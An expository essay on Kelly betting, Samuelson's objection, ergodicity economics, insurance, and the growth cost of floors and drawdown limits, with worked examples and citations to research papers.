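In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman proved that maximising expected log wealth is best in the long run by two standards. He assumed that the gambler faces the same bets every round, that rounds are independent and have finitely many outcomes, that the gambler knows the probabilities and payoffs, and that money is infinitely divisible.

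The first standard is the size of the fortune. Breiman showed that the ratio of any rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's converges to a finite limit with probability one, and that the limit is at most 1 on average. If the rival's shortfalls in expected log growth relative to the Kelly bettor add up to infinity, the ratio goes to zero. This happens to someone who always stakes 10% on the coin, because they fall short by about 0.22% every round. Someone who stakes 10% for the first thousand rounds and then switches to 25% ends up behind by only a fixed factor.

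With a fixed stake, the proof is short. The logarithm of the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's is a sum of independent steps with a positive average, as Busseti and colleagues note, so it grows without limit. Yet for this coin, the average ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is exactly 1 after any number of rounds, even if the rival stakes everything. The average stays at 1 because the rival's lucky runs become larger as they become rarer.

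The Kelly bettor may need many rounds to pull ahead reliably. The chance of being ahead of the person who stakes 10% is only 62% after 100 rounds and 85% after 1,000, and it takes about 2,400 rounds to reach 95%. The chance of being ahead of the bettor who stakes everything is already 96% after 100 rounds.

Breiman's second standard is the time needed to reach a target. Under a technical condition on the payoffs, the Kelly bettor's expected time becomes at least as short as anyone else's as the target grows. For smaller targets, another strategy may be faster, but by no more than a fixed number of rounds. The difference arises because the last win usually overshoots the target. *An Investment Strategy with Overshoot Rebates which Minimizes the Time to Attain* shows that the Kelly rule is fastest for every target if the bettor gets credit for the overshoot, but generally not otherwise.

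*Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (Algoet and Cover, 1988) drops the assumption of independence and lets the market follow any random process. It proves that if an investor maximises expected log return in each period, given everything that has happened so far, no rival can keep pulling ahead at an exponential rate. If the market is also stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistical pattern doesn't change and its averages over time equal its averages over possible outcomes, the investor's wealth grows at a constant rate, which is the highest possible.

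Algoet and Cover still assume that the investor knows the probabilities of the next returns given the past. Their investor cannot borrow, and Iyengar and Cover (2000) describe the result as applying to markets without friction such as transaction costs. The theorem doesn't guarantee a profit, since the highest possible growth rate may be zero or negative.

### Half the stake and double the stake

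Many gamblers and investors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. To see what this costs, let m be the average gain per unit staked and s the average of the squared gain. For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2, so

g(f) ≈ mf − sf²/2.

This is highest at f* = m/s, where growth is m²/(2s). For a bettor who stakes c times that amount,

g(cf*) ≈ (2c − c²) × m²/(2s).

The bracket is three quarters when c = ½ and zero when c = 2, so half the Kelly stake gives three quarters of the full Kelly growth, and double the stake gives none. The coin's growth is close to this pattern, at 0.47% for half Kelly, 0.62% for full Kelly and zero for double. By the same approximation, a cap at half the Kelly stake reduces a perfect bettor's growth by a quarter, but raises growth for anyone who would otherwise stake more than one and a half times the Kelly amount.

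The approximation holds only when the edge is small. According to *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026), the Kelly fraction is close to the average return divided by the variance when the edge is small, but approaches full investment when the edge is large. For the bet that wins 99% of the time, half the Kelly stake keeps only 61% of the growth, and staking double would require borrowing.

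The bettor's wealth grows more slowly but fluctuates much less. With the coin, halving the Kelly stake lowers the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth from 45–50% to 11–13%. Ziemba reports a simulation that he and Donald Hausch published in 1986, in which an investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected gain of 14% of the stake. They ran it 1,000 times for each strategy.

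| Result after 700 bets | Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Average wealth | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Lowest wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that ended without a gain | 13% | 4.6% |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

Bettors also stake less than the Kelly amount because they may misjudge the odds, and someone who overestimates their advantage can easily stake double the right amount. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) compared strategies on horse racing, basketball and football, and an adaptive form of fractional Kelly did well across a wide range of settings.

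### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a reprint of a 1971 article, the economist Paul Samuelson (2011) accepts the theorems and agrees that the Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to end up richer after a long enough series. But he argues that this doesn't make the Kelly rule best, or even approximately best, for people with other preferences, however long the series.

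His counterexample uses utility proportional to x^γ/γ, where x is final wealth and γ is any nonzero number. With γ = 1, the bettor cares only about expected wealth and should stake everything on every round. With γ = −1, utility is −1/x, which heavily penalizes very low wealth. This bettor should stake about 12.5% of their wealth, half the Kelly amount, regardless of the number of rounds.

The cautious person would be exactly as happy never to bet as to follow the Kelly rule, because the expected value of 1/wealth stays constant at the 25% stake, however many rounds they play. At the 12.5% stake, playing 1,000 rounds is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 22-fold increase in wealth. A 10% cap on a Kelly bettor therefore lowers the growth rate but raises the return by this person's standard.

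The best stake also depends on the number of rounds. Long (2026), in *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events*, works out the strategy with the highest median wealth for a bet that wins 60% of the time and is repeated three times. At even odds, the best stake is one third of wealth, while the usual Kelly fraction is one fifth. The median bettor wins two of the three rounds, so the best stake is the Kelly fraction for a bet that wins two thirds of the time. Long proves that the difference between the two strategies disappears as the number of rounds grows. Kelly himself wrote, as *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* notes, that the best strategy for a game that stops at a fixed time depends on how the gambler feels about "being broke or possessing a fortune".

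Ziemba, who defends the Kelly rule, concedes most of this. He agrees that it maximises expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, and his own simulation shows that a Kelly bettor can make 700 favourable bets and lose 98% of the starting wealth. But he says proponents never claimed otherwise. He quotes Harry Markowitz, who pointed out that, with probability one, the portfolio with the higher expected log return eventually gets ahead and stays ahead forever. Markowitz thought this was a good enough reason to say that it "does better" in the long run, but accepted that an investor with a finite life might reasonably choose another portfolio.

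Algoet and Cover defend the rule differently, arguing that many investors may prefer a more objective criterion because utility functions are hard to measure. This is a reasonable argument for using growth as a default, but it doesn't resolve Samuelson's objection. An investor who can't state a utility function may still know they couldn't bear to lose 98% of their savings. The Kelly rule is therefore the right benchmark for whether a cap raises growth, even though Samuelson's question of whether growth is what the bettor wants remains open.

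### A favourable coin and 61 players

People who have a clear advantage often do much worse than they would by following the Kelly rule. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly students of economics and finance or young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The researchers told players that the coin came up heads 60% of the time. Players could bet any amount they had, on heads or tails, at even money. They would keep what they had at the end, up to a maximum of $250, which they learned only when they came close to it.

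The Kelly fraction for this game is 20%. Haghani and Dewey calculate that a player who always staked between 10% and 20% of their money on heads had about a 95% chance of reaching the maximum. Only 21% of the players reached it, counting everyone who finished with at least $200. Another 28% went bust, meaning they finished with less than $2.

The average stake was 15% of the player's money, below the Kelly fraction. The problem was that players varied their stakes erratically. Some doubled their bets after losing, and 18 of the 61 staked everything on a single flip. Such a bet had a 40% chance of losing on heads and 60% on tails, so if each of the 18 made only one, about 7 to 11 of them would have gone bust that way. About 17 players went bust, so other bad bets must have contributed. Two thirds of the players bet on tails at least once, although tails was less likely to win.

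A 20% cap on every bet would have prevented the all-in bets and the largest attempts to win back losses, without slowing growth for anyone who followed the Kelly rule. It would also have made bets on tails less costly, though these lose money on average at any size. A limit on the average stake would not have helped a typical player.

Some of the large bets may have been more sensible than they look. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) shows that staking up to 100% of the money in the game can be rational for someone with logarithmic utility who has other wealth, if winnings are unlimited. Losing $25 would hardly ruin a person with savings. But winnings in the experiment were capped, and a player who staked everything early risked losing a very good chance of winning $250. The argument also doesn't explain the bets on tails.

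Language models have done badly at a harder version of the task, in which they had to find the favourable bets themselves. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2026 on betting through a simulated season of English Premier League football and scored them on the growth of their log wealth. Every model lost money on average over five attempts, and several went bust. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8% on average.

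The bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5.3%, so a model needed a substantial advantage to break even. The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny. A model that bet only pennies would have kept nearly all its money, so capping bets at a penny would have raised every model's average return.

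## Ergodicity economics: averages over time against averages over possible outcomes

Ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters at the London Mathematical Laboratory, models people as maximising the growth rate of their wealth over time. When wealth compounds, it gives the same advice as the Kelly rule. Samuelson accepted that the Kelly rule gives the fastest growth but denied that everyone should want the fastest growth. Peters makes a broader claim, arguing that expected value, and even expected utility, is often the wrong thing for an individual to maximise. If he is right, a survival constraint that raises the growth rate is a gain even when it lowers expected wealth.

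### One person, one history

Peters claims in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019) that many puzzles in economics disappear once economists ask whether a process is ergodic.

1. Wealth often compounds, so gains and losses are proportional to what a person already has.
2. Compounding wealth isn't ergodic, so its average over possible outcomes differs from what happens to one person over time.
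3. Each person lives through only one history.
4. A person should therefore choose whatever gives the highest time-average growth rate, which is the rate at which wealth compounds along a single very long history.

How far wealth compounds is an empirical question, and it varies from person to person. In *Insurance as an ergodicity problem* (2023), Peters gives examples of compounding that include a savings account, a car that lets its owner reach new places of work, and a house fire that leads to further costs. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2026), Peters and Adamou suggest that someone who earns wages but has no savings is closer to the additive case, in which gains and losses don't depend on current wealth.

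It is a mathematical fact that compounding wealth isn't ergodic. For example, with the coin that adds 50% or takes 40%, staking everything raises expected wealth but makes each player poorer in the long run. No one doubts that people have only one history, either. Peters writes that if he lost a game of chance, it would be "cold comfort" that an imagined copy of himself had won.

The disagreement is about the last step, turning these facts into a rule for choosing. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, write that maximising the expected value of a quantity that isn't ergodic "cannot be considered rational for an individual". In Peters and Adamou's precise version of the rule, an agent should prefer one way of managing wealth to another if the probability that it leaves the agent richer than the other would approaches 1 as time passes.

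"Long enough" can mean thousands of rounds, as it did for the Kelly bettor who wanted to be reliably ahead of someone staking 10%. Peters and Adamou concede that luck determines the result of any finite sequence. A person who will play only 50 rounds can therefore accept the first three steps and reject the fourth.

### The ergodicity transformation

When wealth compounds, the size of each gain or loss depends on how much the player has at the time. A player who stakes everything on the coin gains $50 or loses $40 with $100 in hand, and gains $500 or loses $400 with $1,000. But each round adds 0.405 to the logarithm of wealth or subtracts 0.511, however much the player has. The average change in the logarithm is therefore the same over time as over possible outcomes, at −0.053 per round.

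Peters and Adamou call such a function an ergodicity transformation. It converts wealth into a quantity whose changes are ergodic, so the expected value of those changes gives the time-average growth rate. If wealth compounds, the transformation is the logarithm. If gains and losses are additive, as for someone who always bets $10, the dollar changes are already ergodic and the transformation is linear.

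For other processes, the transformation has to stretch or squeeze the scale of wealth until random fluctuations are the same size everywhere. Suppose that wealth x changes at each moment by a predictable amount a(x) plus a random amount of typical size b(x). The slope of the transformation v must then be

v′(x) = β / b(x),

where β is a constant. If b(x) is constant, v is a straight line, and if b(x) is proportional to x, v is the logarithm. If fluctuations grow with the square root of wealth, v is the square root. If fluctuations shrink as wealth grows, v curves upwards, and an agent who wants fast growth should seek out risk, because a large fortune is then hard to lose.

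Some processes have no such transformation. The predictable part must also satisfy

a(x) = b(x) × (α/β + b′(x)/2),

where α is another constant. For an investor whose wealth compounds, b(x) is proportional to x, so a(x) has to be as well. A fixed salary breaks this condition. Someone who has both a salary and shares therefore has no exact transformation, although the logarithm becomes a good approximation if the shares grow until the salary hardly matters. (As Baumann and colleagues report, researchers have also built time-average growth rates into the training of learning agents.)

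Since the eighteenth century, economists have used the same curves as utility functions, which describe how much a person values different amounts of money. Under expected utility theory, a person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, and the shape of the curve depends on the person's preferences. In ergodicity economics, it depends on how wealth changes. The two theories imply the same choices whenever the curves match, but they differ on how those choices should change with circumstances. According to Peters, the same person should ignore risk where gains are additive and become cautious where they compound.

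### Why both sides can gain from insurance

Suppose that a person with $100,000 has a 5% chance each year of losing $90,000, and an insurer offers to cover the loss for $6,000. The expected loss is $4,500, so the policy costs the buyer $1,500 in expected wealth. But the buyer's growth rate rises from

0.05 × ln(0.1) = −0.115

to ln(0.94) = −0.062. The buyer has no other income in this example, so wealth shrinks either way, but by 6% a year with the policy and by 10.9% without it.

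An insurer with $1,000,000 also gains. Its growth rate, which would otherwise be zero, becomes

0.95 × ln(1.006) + 0.05 × ln(0.916) = 0.0013,

or about 0.13% a year. Any premium between about $4,700 and $10,900 raises both growth rates.

Over time, the policy greatly raises the typical result. If the premium stays at 6% of wealth and the possible loss at 90%, an insured person has about $4,500 left after 50 years. An uninsured person has about $10,000 in expectation, but the median is $1,000. About 28% of uninsured people suffer at most one loss and end up richer than the insured.

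*Insurance makes wealth grow faster* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) works through a similar case, adapted from the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. A merchant with $100,000 sends out a ship that will earn $4,000 if it arrives. The ship has a 5% chance of sinking and would cost $30,000 to replace. An insurer with $1,000,000 offers to cover the ship and the lost profit for $1,800. The policy lowers the merchant's expected wealth by $100 but raises the merchant's growth rate by about 0.23 percentage points a month and the insurer's by about 0.007 points.

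Peters and Adamou took up the problem because the economist Kenneth Arrow had complained that economic theory didn't explain well why insurance exists. Any price that raises one side's expected wealth lowers the other's by the same amount, so no price suits both. They add that an expected value already contains a kind of insurance, because it is what each of many shipowners would receive if they shared all their gains and losses equally. A lone merchant who rejects a policy because it lowers his expected wealth is therefore comparing it with imaginary insurance sold at cost.

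The insurer's size also matters. An insurer with only $50,000 that sells the $6,000 policy expects a profit of $1,500 but has a 5% chance of going bankrupt from that one contract. Peters and Adamou note that an insurer that cared only about expected profit would sign it. A rule against selling policies it couldn't pay out on would lower the insurer's expected profit but raise its growth rate, which would be minus infinity if it sold the policy.

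But insurance doesn't show which theory is right. Peters and Adamou acknowledge that logarithmic utility leads to exactly the same calculation, and they show that the merchant and the insurer would also both sign the contract under square-root utility. They object that economists can choose a utility function to fit almost any behaviour, whereas the logarithm follows from the way wealth grows.

The result also depends on compounding. Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024) say the gain to both sides follows from assuming that risks are proportional to wealth and that people maximise time-average growth. If gains and losses are additive, the transformation is linear, and one side's gain is again the other's loss.

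### What people do when wealth compounds

If ergodicity economics describes how people behave, they should become more cautious when gains and losses compound. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 18 people in Copenhagen over two days. Participants started each day with 1,000 kroner, about $155, and first watched how each of nine images changed their wealth. On one day the images added or subtracted fixed sums, and on the other they multiplied wealth by fixed factors. Participants then made 312 choices between gambles, each with an even chance of either of two images. They didn't see the results, and at the end the experimenters applied ten randomly chosen outcomes to each person's wealth.

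The researchers summarised each person's choices with a risk-aversion parameter. It is 0 for someone with linear utility, who ignores risk, and 1 for someone with logarithmic utility. Ergodicity economics predicts 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, and the average increase was 1.00.

Linear and logarithmic utility favored different gambles in only 25 of the 312 choices. On the multiplicative day, participants made the logarithmic choice in 72% of these cases, as predicted. On the additive day, they should mostly have made the linear choice, but they split almost evenly between the two.

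Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, had criticised an early version of this experiment. They argued that it was a mistake to analyse each choice as if its outcome were paid immediately, because participants received only a final payment. They also argued that people find compounding harder to work out and are more cautious when unsure of the odds, which could produce the same pattern without anyone trying to maximise growth.

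In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues asked 81 people to make 80 choices between two bets, shown as numbers instead of images. Half the choices had additive outcomes and half had multiplicative ones. Except in a few choices where one option was obviously better, the two bets had the same expected value, but one was riskier. In the multiplicative half, the safer bet always gave faster growth. Participants who saw a running clock, which was meant to make them choose more intuitively, chose the safer bet more often than the others when outcomes were multiplicative (P = 0.00007), but not when they were additive.

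This is weaker evidence for the theory. The researchers compared timed with untimed participants, not one setting with the other, so the result mainly shows that time pressure has different effects in the two settings. Only the six people with the most capital at the end won cash, which gave everyone a reason to take risks. The participants also had formal training in expected values, which the researchers mention as a possible influence.

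The best test so far is *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026), by Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters. They registered their design and analysis before collecting data. Their 58 participants made 160 choices in each condition, again between pairs of images they had learned about. This time participants saw their wealth change after every choice and were paid in proportion to their final wealth, about $75 on average.

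All 58 participants were more risk-averse when wealth compounded. The group estimates of risk aversion were 0.10 in the additive condition and 1.06 in the multiplicative one, close to the predicted 0 and 1. People who were more cautious than others in one condition tended to be so in the other (a correlation of 0.44), but the differences between people were small compared with the effect of changing the condition. The estimation method pulls each person's result towards the group average, so individuals may have varied more than the unanimous result suggests.

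Updating wealth after every choice addresses part of the criticism by Doctor and colleagues. Participants were also about equally good in both conditions at picking the better of two images. But ranking images is easier than working out how a long series of them will affect wealth, so uncertainty about compounding could still explain some of the caution.

The study also compares ergodicity economics with a narrow form of expected utility theory, in which people apply one fixed utility function to their current wealth in the game. A player with logarithmic utility who looks ahead to the final payment might also behave differently in the two conditions. Suppose the player has 1,000 points and expects to win 3,000 more. Losing 400 points now would reduce the expected final total by a tenth in the additive game, whereas losing 40% now would reduce the final total by 40% in the multiplicative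 game, whatever happens later. This player would therefore be bolder in the additive game, although a risk-aversion estimate as low as 0.10 would require expected winnings of roughly nine times current wealth.

### Why behaviour can't settle what to maximise

These experiments are good evidence that people can adjust their caution within minutes to the way their wealth changes, but they don't show whether people are right to do so. Nobody faced ruin, because participants couldn't lose their own money and Skjold and colleagues kept wealth within a useful range. Even if participants had maximised growth perfectly, that would not answer Samuelson's objection, because he never denied that people might choose to maximise growth.

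Peters and his colleagues don't treat behaviour as the final test either. In their insurance paper, Peters and Adamou write that if someone's choices don't fit the assumed dynamics, one should ask whether the dynamics are different or whether the person "may be making bad decisions". People can choose badly, as Haghani and Dewey's players did when betting, so choices that fit the standard don't prove it correct.

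### The faster-growing process that nearly everyone would reject

Doctor and colleagues give an example in which the growth rate seems to be a bad standard. A person with $10,000 must choose between two three-round processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, so the person is certain to end up with less than a cent. In each round, Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 99.99% and otherwise by 10^(−200,000), which leaves essentially nothing.

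Process B gives a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million, and nearly everyone would choose it. But process A has the higher growth rate. In powers of ten, A's growth rate is −3 per round, and B's is

0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−200,000) = −19.

Peters and Adamou's criterion concerns the long run, and three rounds is a short time. If both processes continued indefinitely, a person in process A would be more likely than not to be ahead of a person in process B after about 6,900 rounds, but by then their fortune would be far too small to buy anything. The example is also slightly unfair, because both growth rates are negative and someone who wanted fast growth would refuse both processes if they could.

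This reply no longer works if we change the example so that process A adds 1% every round for certain and the rare disaster in process B multiplies wealth by 10^(−10,000). Process A then has a positive growth rate and process B a slightly negative one. After three rounds, A leaves $10,303, while B still gives a 99.97% chance of $10 million. Most people would presumably still choose B, but a person who maximised the growth rate would choose A, as would anyone subject to a survival constraint that allowed no risk of ruin.

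The conflict depends on having to stake everything. If the person can put 99% of their wealth into process B each round and keep 1% back, wealth grows by a factor of about 9.9 per round, and B has a much higher growth rate than the alternative. A rule requiring a small reserve would then cost very little, while a ban on process B would cost nearly $10 million. The example is therefore a good argument against using growth rates for short, all-or-nothing choices, but a weaker one against using them to decide how much to stake.

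### Does expected utility assume ergodicity?

Peters argues that economists who use expected utility unknowingly assume that the average over possible outcomes shows what will happen over time. Doctor and colleagues reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time. It ranks probability distributions, including those in a one-time decision. Nobody has to receive the expected utility, just as nobody who rolls a die ever gets 3.5. They point out that the best-known justifications of the theory, by Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage, don't use averages over people or over time. They argue that Peters's own theory does need ergodicity, to make the growth rate equal to an expected value.

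Peters and Adamou argue that expected utility is irrelevant to someone who will never experience it. They write that an agent who maximises it is "guaranteed (with probability one) to lose actual utility over time", unless the utility function happens to be the ergodicity transformation. This is true of someone with linear utility who stakes everything on the coin, but not in general. The cautious bettor in Samuelson's counterexample, whose utility is −1/wealth, still grows richer in the long run, so their utility rises too.

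Doctor and colleagues also object that people don't aim to maximise their wealth at the end of their lives. They want to avoid large temporary falls in income and to spend more while raising children, and a single growth rate can't represent these preferences.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, argues that the theory makes too few predictions for anyone to test it. He considers an investor who divides money between shares and a safe asset. To maximise growth, the investor should put a fraction of

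(expected return on shares − safe return) / variance of the share returns

into shares. Under the usual form of expected utility theory, the investor should divide this fraction by a number that measures personal risk aversion. If shares return 7% on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and the safe asset returns 2%, a growth maximiser invests 125% of their wealth in shares, borrowing the extra. Someone with a risk aversion of 3 invests 42%. With a risk aversion of 1, the theories agree.

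Toda accepts that this prediction is testable in principle. His main complaint is that the theory offers nothing on a slightly more complex problem, in which someone earns, spends and invests in youth, middle age and retirement. This seems a serious gap, because a person who wanted only the fastest growth of wealth would never spend anything. The 2026 paper by Peters and Adamou extends the theory to many more ways in which wealth can change, but its agents still only accumulate wealth.

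Peters and Adamou answer Toda's charge that the theory can't be falsified by arguing that a change in the way wealth grows should change a person's apparent utility function, and that an experiment could show that it doesn't. The results of Skjold and colleagues support this answer, because the participants' caution could have stayed the same in both conditions, which would have counted heavily against the theory. Toda's charge therefore fails against the theory's predictions about behaviour, but no experiment of this kind could refute the separate claim that people ought to maximise growth.

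Ford and Kay (2023) argue in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. According to a reply by Hulme, Vanhoyweghen, Peters and colleagues (2023), Ford and Kay also hold that ergodicity economics works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. Hulme and colleagues respond that uncertainty is large in the cases the theory covers.

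Each side has a point, because the growth rate becomes more certain over time while wealth becomes less certain. After 10,000 rounds with the coin, a Kelly bettor has about a 95% chance of an average growth rate between 0.40% and 0.84% per round. But a bettor whose luck is one standard deviation above the median is about 70,000 times richer than the median bettor. So only someone who cares about the growth rate, rather than the money, can regard the result as nearly settled.

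### Ruin under either theory

For many decisions about ruin, it doesn't matter which side is right. The table shows the highest premium that the person with $100,000 should pay to insure against a 5% chance of losing $90,000.

| What the buyer maximises | Highest premium worth paying |
|---|---|
| Expected wealth | $4,500 |
| Expected square root of wealth | $6,721 |
| Growth rate, or expected log wealth | $10,875 |
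| Expected value of −1/wealth | $31,034 |

Everyone except the person who maximises expected wealth would buy the policy at $6,000. A law requiring that person to buy it would lower their expected wealth but raise their growth rate. At a premium of $12,000, the same law would lower both. Someone with utility of −1/wealth would still want the policy at that price, so a rule that slows growth can be worthwhile to a cautious enough person.

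Peters's theory gives an objective for judging such rules, but it doesn't cover every kind of ruin. It gives a clear answer for the delivery robot, whose average return per time step falls to zero if it always goes through the crowd. The gambler who starts with 20 units and wins 55% of even-money bets is a harder case, because staking one unit per round gives a 98.2% chance of gaining 0.1 units per round on average without ever going broke, and a 1.8% chance of ending with nothing.

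Suppose the alternative is a job that pays 0.05 units per round for certain. In the long run, the gambler is richer than the worker with probability 98.2%, and playing longer never brings this closer to 1. Neither choice is better by Peters and Adamou's criterion. The time-average growth rate doesn't help, because it is 0.1 in some histories and zero in others. The gambler has to decide whether a 1.8% chance of ruin is acceptable, using either a utility function or an explicit limit.

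## Floors, drawdown limits and liquidation thresholds: what an explicit limit costs

Many investors work under an explicit limit on losses. A floor is an amount their wealth must never fall below, and a drawdown limit caps how far it may fall from its highest point so far. Neither can speed up growth for an investor who knows the odds and already bets for the fastest growth. How much a limit slows growth depends mainly on whether the floor moves. A liquidation threshold, at which a lender or employer shuts the investor down, is instead part of the investor's situation, so it changes which stake is best in the first place.

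### A fixed floor costs time, a moving floor costs growth

Suppose an investor has $100 and must never fall below $80. Cash earns nothing, and shares return 5% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%. The Kelly fraction is 125%, and the highest possible growth rate is about 3.1% a year. Nielsen (2013), in *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule*, explains that the investor should ignore the capital below the floor and invest the rest as if it were their total wealth. The investor therefore starts with 125% of the $20 cushion, or $25, in shares. If wealth falls to $90, they hold $12.50 in shares, and at $80 they hold none.

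The cushion grows at the full Kelly rate, so the fixed floor doesn't lower the long-run growth rate. But the investor is growing $20 instead of $100, so they eventually have about a fifth as much as someone with no floor, and reach the same wealth about 50 years later.

A drawdown limit costs more, because the floor rises with every new peak. Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, studied an investor whose wealth W must stay above a share λ of its peak M. For an investor who wants the fastest growth, their rule is to hold

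f* × (W − λM)

in shares, where f* is the Kelly fraction. Kardaras, Obłój and Platen (2012), in *The numéraire property and long-term growth optimality for drawdown-constrained investments*, show what this does to growth. Let X be the wealth of a Kelly investor with no limit who starts with $1, and let H be the highest value X has reached. Now define

Y = λH^(1−λ) + (1 − λ)X·H^(−λ).

When X is at its peak, H, the two terms add up to H^(1−λ), which is also the peak of Y. The first term is therefore λ times Y's peak, which is the floor, and the second term is the cushion. While X is below its peak, H doesn't change, so the cushion rises and falls in proportion to X, as Grossman and Zhou's rule requires.

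The logarithm of Y's peak is always 1 − λ times the logarithm of X's peak. Both investors keep returning to their peaks, so over the long run their wealth grows as fast as their peaks do. The limited investor's growth rate is therefore 1 − λ times the maximum. No other strategy that obeys the limit can grow faster, because Kardaras and colleagues prove that every such strategy comes from some unlimited strategy by the same formula, and no unlimited strategy outgrows Kelly's. The proof assumes that prices move without jumps and that trading is free.

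| Largest fall from the peak allowed | Long-run growth per year | Years to double | Growth if the investor always kept the share held at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.1% | 22 | 3.1% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 44 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 111 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 222 | 0.6% |

The last column shows how much growth an investor gives up for the guarantee. An investor with a 20% drawdown limit holds 25% of their wealth in shares when their wealth is at its peak, and less after a fall. If they always held 25%, their wealth would grow almost twice as fast, but they would sooner or later break the limit.

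The shadow price of a constraint is the return lost at the optimum when the constraint tightens by one unit. Under a drawdown limit, each extra percentage point of peak wealth that the investor protects lowers growth by 1% of the maximum growth rate, so the shadow price is constant. A cap on the stake reduces growth much less at first. Capping the stake at 90% of the Kelly amount lowers growth by 1%, while a floor at 10% of the peak lowers it by 10%. Even such a low floor reduces growth this much because Kelly investors are often far below their peak. In this model, they spend half their time below half of their peak wealth and a tenth of their time below a tenth of it.

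An investor could also obey the limit by following the full Kelly rule until wealth first touches the floor. Kardaras and colleagues point out that this investor would then have to hold cash forever. Wealth is certain to touch the floor eventually, so the long-run growth rate is zero.

Even under the best rule, an investor just above the floor holds so little in shares that wealth hardly moves. Nielsen calls this the "dead zone". A very good trader might have an average excess return equal to the standard deviation of the returns, which gives full Kelly growth of 50% a year. If the floor is fixed at $90 and this trader's wealth has fallen from $100 to $91, the cushion above the floor must grow tenfold, from $1 to $10, to get back to $100. That typically takes 4.6 years.

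A limit that resets reduces growth less than one that doesn't. Nielsen describes funds where a trader who loses 10% during a month must stop taking risks until the next month begins. The growth-optimal strategy then depends on the time left as well as the distance to the stop. Near the end of the month, the trader can go back almost to the full Kelly stake unless wealth is very close to the stop, because there is little time left to hit the stop and hitting it would forfeit little growth before the next month.

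### When losses come in jumps

Floors are harder to guarantee when wealth can fall a long way in one step. Hsieh (2026) proves in *On Control of Drawdown* that an investor is certain to stay within a drawdown limit if and only if, at every step, the largest possible loss is no larger than the current cushion. Guaranteeing the limit therefore requires knowing the largest possible loss. An investor who holds shares worth five times the cushion will end up below the floor if prices drop by more than 20% before they can sell.

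Hsieh and Barmish use a bet that illustrates what different limits cost. The bet gains 15% of the stake with probability 95% and loses 95% of it otherwise. The Kelly stake is 67% of the bettor's wealth, which gives growth of 4.1% per bet. At that stake, a single loss takes 63% of the bettor's wealth, and they find that the largest drawdown averages 90%.

Suppose the bettor wants the largest drawdown to average no more than 20%. Hsieh and Barmish find that the stake must fall to about 10%. The growth rate is then

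0.95 × ln(1.015) + 0.05 × ln(0.905) = 0.0092,

or about 0.9% per bet, so the limit costs more than three quarters of the growth. The bettor typically needs 76 bets to double their money instead of 17. The limit also applies only to the average. Three losses in a row would still take 26% of the bettor's wealth, and over a longer series of bets the average largest drawdown rises, so the stake would have to be smaller still.

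A firm guarantee reduces growth only slightly more if the bettor can vary the stake. Under Grossman and Zhou's rule with a floor at 80% of the peak, the bettor stakes 67% of the cushion, which is 13.3% of wealth at the peak and 5.6% after one loss. Wealth then grows by 0.81% to 0.84% per bet and never falls more than 20% below its peak. *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005) proves that the rule is no longer optimal when betting happens in separate rounds, so a better rule may sacrifice even less growth.

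A bettor who always stakes the same share would give up far more return for this guarantee, because the stake has to be safe even if every bet loses. The largest safe share is 2.3% for 10 bets and 0.23% for 100. Hsieh proves that the best strategy based on the cushion has an expected return at least as high as that of any constant share under the same limit. With at least two bets and a constant share that is profitable on average, the cushion strategy's expected return is strictly higher.

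Hsieh's condition would allow a stake of up to 21% at the peak. But losing a 21% stake would leave the bettor exactly on the floor, unable to bet again, so obeying the limit doesn't by itself protect long-run growth.

### Allowing a small chance of a large loss

A bettor might accept a small chance of large losses rather than rule them out. Busseti and colleagues look for the bets that make wealth grow fastest while keeping the chance that it ever falls below a share α of its starting level less than β. For example, if α is 0.7 and β is 0.1, the chance of ever losing more than 30% of starting wealth must be less than 10%.

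This problem is hard to solve directly, because the chance depends on the whole history of bets. Busseti and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition on a single round. If G is the factor by which wealth changes in one round, they require

E[G^(−R)] ≤ 1, where R = ln β / ln α.

The chance of wealth ever falling below α is then less than α^R, which equals β. The argument is the same as for the insurer's bound on ruin, with the logarithm of wealth in place of the surplus. In the example R is 6.46, so the same condition also limits the chance of ever losing half to 0.5^6.46, or about 1.1%.

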